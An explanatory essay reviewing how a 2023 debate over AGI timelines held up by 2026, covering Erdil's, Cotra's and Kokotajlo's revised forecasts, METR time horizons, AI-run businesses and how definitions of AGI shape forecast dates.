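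By late 2026, AI had reached something like stage 4, about a year late. METR estimates that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is close to the doubling Kokotajlo described, but the new memory features in AI products rely on notes and summaries, not continual training. Stage 5 has not happened, since people still choose the research and make the most important decisions. The date for stage 6 has passed too, but Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and that his median for AGI had been 2027. The debaters' stage 4 figures would be too high now, because reaching the stage a year late leaves less time before 2027 ends.

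### How Erdil's predictions turned out

Erdil also described what he expected the next decade to look like. Two of his predictions are specific enough to check.

| Prediction in November 2023 | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students | Perhaps 5 years | Less than 2 years |
| A single AI company earns about $30 billion a year | 10 years | About 2.5 years by run rate, 3 by booked revenue |

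AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, though Cotra notes that none of them solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

The date when revenue passes Erdil's mark depends on how we measure revenue. A run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company reaches a given run rate well before it earns that much in a year. In December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined run rate of $30.5 billion, but they earned only about $17 billion that year. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in May 2026. Even if its sales stopped growing then, it would earn $31 billion from May to December (47 × 8 / 12), enough to pass Erdil's mark in booked revenue for 2026.

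Both events happened roughly three times as fast as Erdil expected. If everything else did too, his 40 years would shrink to 13, which was Cotra's forecast. But he also expected AI to be valuable without transforming the economy, and to pass for human in conversation while being unable to take over an ordinary job. AI's record in paid work still broadly fits those expectations. Success at mathematics contests doesn't show that AI can learn a job, and a company can earn $30 billion by selling tools that help people with parts of their work.

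### How the debaters have changed their minds

In 2025, Erdil shortened his median forecast from 40 years to 30, or about 2055. He accepted that mathematics and revenue had advanced two or three times as fast as he expected. But he thought that coherence over long tasks and the ability to plan and act independently were improving at about the rate he had predicted, so he didn't shorten his whole forecast by the same factor.

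That was before GPT-6 Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3. According to the dialogue's closing summary, his forecast would be more like Cotra's if AI passed the video-game test. The test required both quick learning and far transfer, and so far AI has shown only the quick learning. If passing the full test would have moved him from 40 years to 13, passing half of it might have moved him to the geometric mean, √(40 × 13) ≈ 23 years, or about 2046. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that the ARC-AGI-3 results should take many years off a long forecast without bringing it close to 2027.

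Cotra has shortened her forecast several times. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), her 2020 report on the computing power needed to match the brain gave a median of 2050. About a year after the dialogue, she wrote that her forecast had shortened substantially and was now close to that of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose forecast was about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's. She had expected AI to take two to three years to master a new set of tests of multi-step work, but it seemed likely to take only half that time. When Wiblin interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in October 2025, she expected AI to become better than any human expert at remote computer work in the early 2030s.

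In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest METR time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra then called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. But she kept her estimate that AI had about a 10% chance of fully automating AI research in 2026, because models still seemed worse than researchers at judgement and creativity.

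Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives dates from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, for an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

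These later forecasts are for different milestones, but we can still compare them with the 2023 medians. Replacing software engineers is easier than replacing people in 99% of remote jobs, so Kokotajlo presumably now expects the remote-jobs milestone after mid-2028, later than he did in 2023. Cotra's newer milestone is harder than the remote-jobs one, so she presumably expects AI to reach the latter in the early 2030s at the latest. The earliest of the 2023 forecasts has therefore moved later, and the other two have moved earlier.

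### Evidence for both sides in 2026

Wiblin points out that AI agents became reliable enough to be useful for programming within a couple of months at the end of 2025, though he saw no progress on continual learning. The best explanation he knew was that developers had used more data and computing power, and that models made fewer mistakes at each step. This is good evidence against the claim that agents must learn like people before they can do valuable work.

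He found much less progress when AI had to run a business. The company Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it sometimes failed to order food, and once bought 120 eggs that the café couldn't cook. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

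Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the losses alone prove little. A simulated vending-machine business gives a clearer comparison, in which the best models turned $500 into about $10,000, while the designers thought a good human player could make over $60,000. Wiblin said any sensible person would step back and work out a strategy, but the models didn't. These results predate July 2026, so they don't cover the models that later mastered ARC-AGI-3.

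He thinks one of the main open questions is whether the gap between clear and messy tasks is shrinking. Until someone measures that, faster progress in programming is a good reason to expect other well-defined remote work to be automated sooner, but a weaker reason to expect the same for management.

### Forecasts that depend on learning

Dwarkesh Patel gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as humans do by 2032. His date for an AI that could prepare a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, is 2028. He expects the chance of AGI in any given year to fall after 2030, because companies can't keep increasing training compute fourfold every year. His forecast could therefore be decades too early if the breakthrough doesn't come by the early 2030s.

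In a reply that appears to be his, Kokotajlo gives even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expects AI to become a superhuman programmer first, then speed up research so much that advances that seem likely in 2032 arrive within months. Before that, developers could train models further on recent work every week, and eventually every day, as a clumsy substitute for real continual learning. His forecast is four years earlier than Patel's mainly because he accepts the argument that AI can solve the problem by doing research.

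Greenblatt also expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected AI companies to soon start training runs of 10²⁷ calculations, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If a machine could learn as much as a person from the same amount of computation, companies could immediately build systems far more capable than people. So AGI, if defined as human-level learning, may arrive together with superintelligence.

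The AI Futures Project takes a different approach. None of the reasons it gives for its new dates concerns continual learning. It relies heavily on METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo now thinks an automated coder needs an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person one year, down from three. He also reduced his estimate of how long horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4. A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours:

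months needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / 12 hours)

| Doubling time | One-year tasks | Three-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| 5.5 months | Mid-2029 | Early 2030 |

The match with Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date is partly a coincidence, because the calculation uses the horizon for 50% success, while he uses the shorter horizon for 80% success and expects growth to accelerate.

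This method can predict the automation of programming only if a long time horizon gives a system what a person gains from experience. Cotra suggests it might, because most year-long projects can be divided into pieces that take a few weeks. If AI agents could reliably do 80 hours of work and keep thorough records, some could plan a project while others did the pieces, and none would need to remember all of it. She doubts this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways their records don't capture. Dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

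Cotra has also made a forecast that tests new-task learning more directly. In January 2026 she was about 80% confident that AI would still not match a top player's win rate at *Slay the Spire 2*, or a similarly complicated new game, by the end of the year. The model must not have seen guides to the game or trained on it, but it may practise as a person would. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported victory in one randomised challenge falls well short of showing that AI has reached this level, because a single win is weak evidence of how often it would win.

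### What the definition assumes

Forecasts of "AGI" can differ by years even when people agree about everything that will happen, because they define the term differently. Suppose a forecaster expects specially trained systems to be able to do 90% of remote work by 2032, and machines that learn like people to arrive in 2040. Her date for AGI is 2032 if the term means being able to do most remote work, and 2040 if it means being able to learn any job as a person does. The second definition makes human-like learning a strict bottleneck for AGI, so the 2040 date is not evidence about whether such learning is a bottleneck for automation.

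| Milestone | Forecast | Does the definition require human-like learning? |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies would rather lose their software engineers than AI | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | No |
| Firing all technical staff would slow the leading AI company's progress by less than 25% | Cotra: 10% chance by the end of 2026 | No, though choosing good research might |
| AI can replace people in 99% of the remote jobs that existed in 2023 | Erdil: about 2055 | No, if training can cover the jobs |
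| AI does better than any expert at remote tasks | Cotra: early 2030s | Only for tasks that experts have to learn as they go |
| AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Patel: 2032 | Yes |

Loose definitions cause the opposite problem. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a ten-person conference panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of the panellists thought it would probably arrive by 2030, yet eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra asked about the apparent contradiction, some panellists used a much weaker definition and said that we more or less have AGI already.
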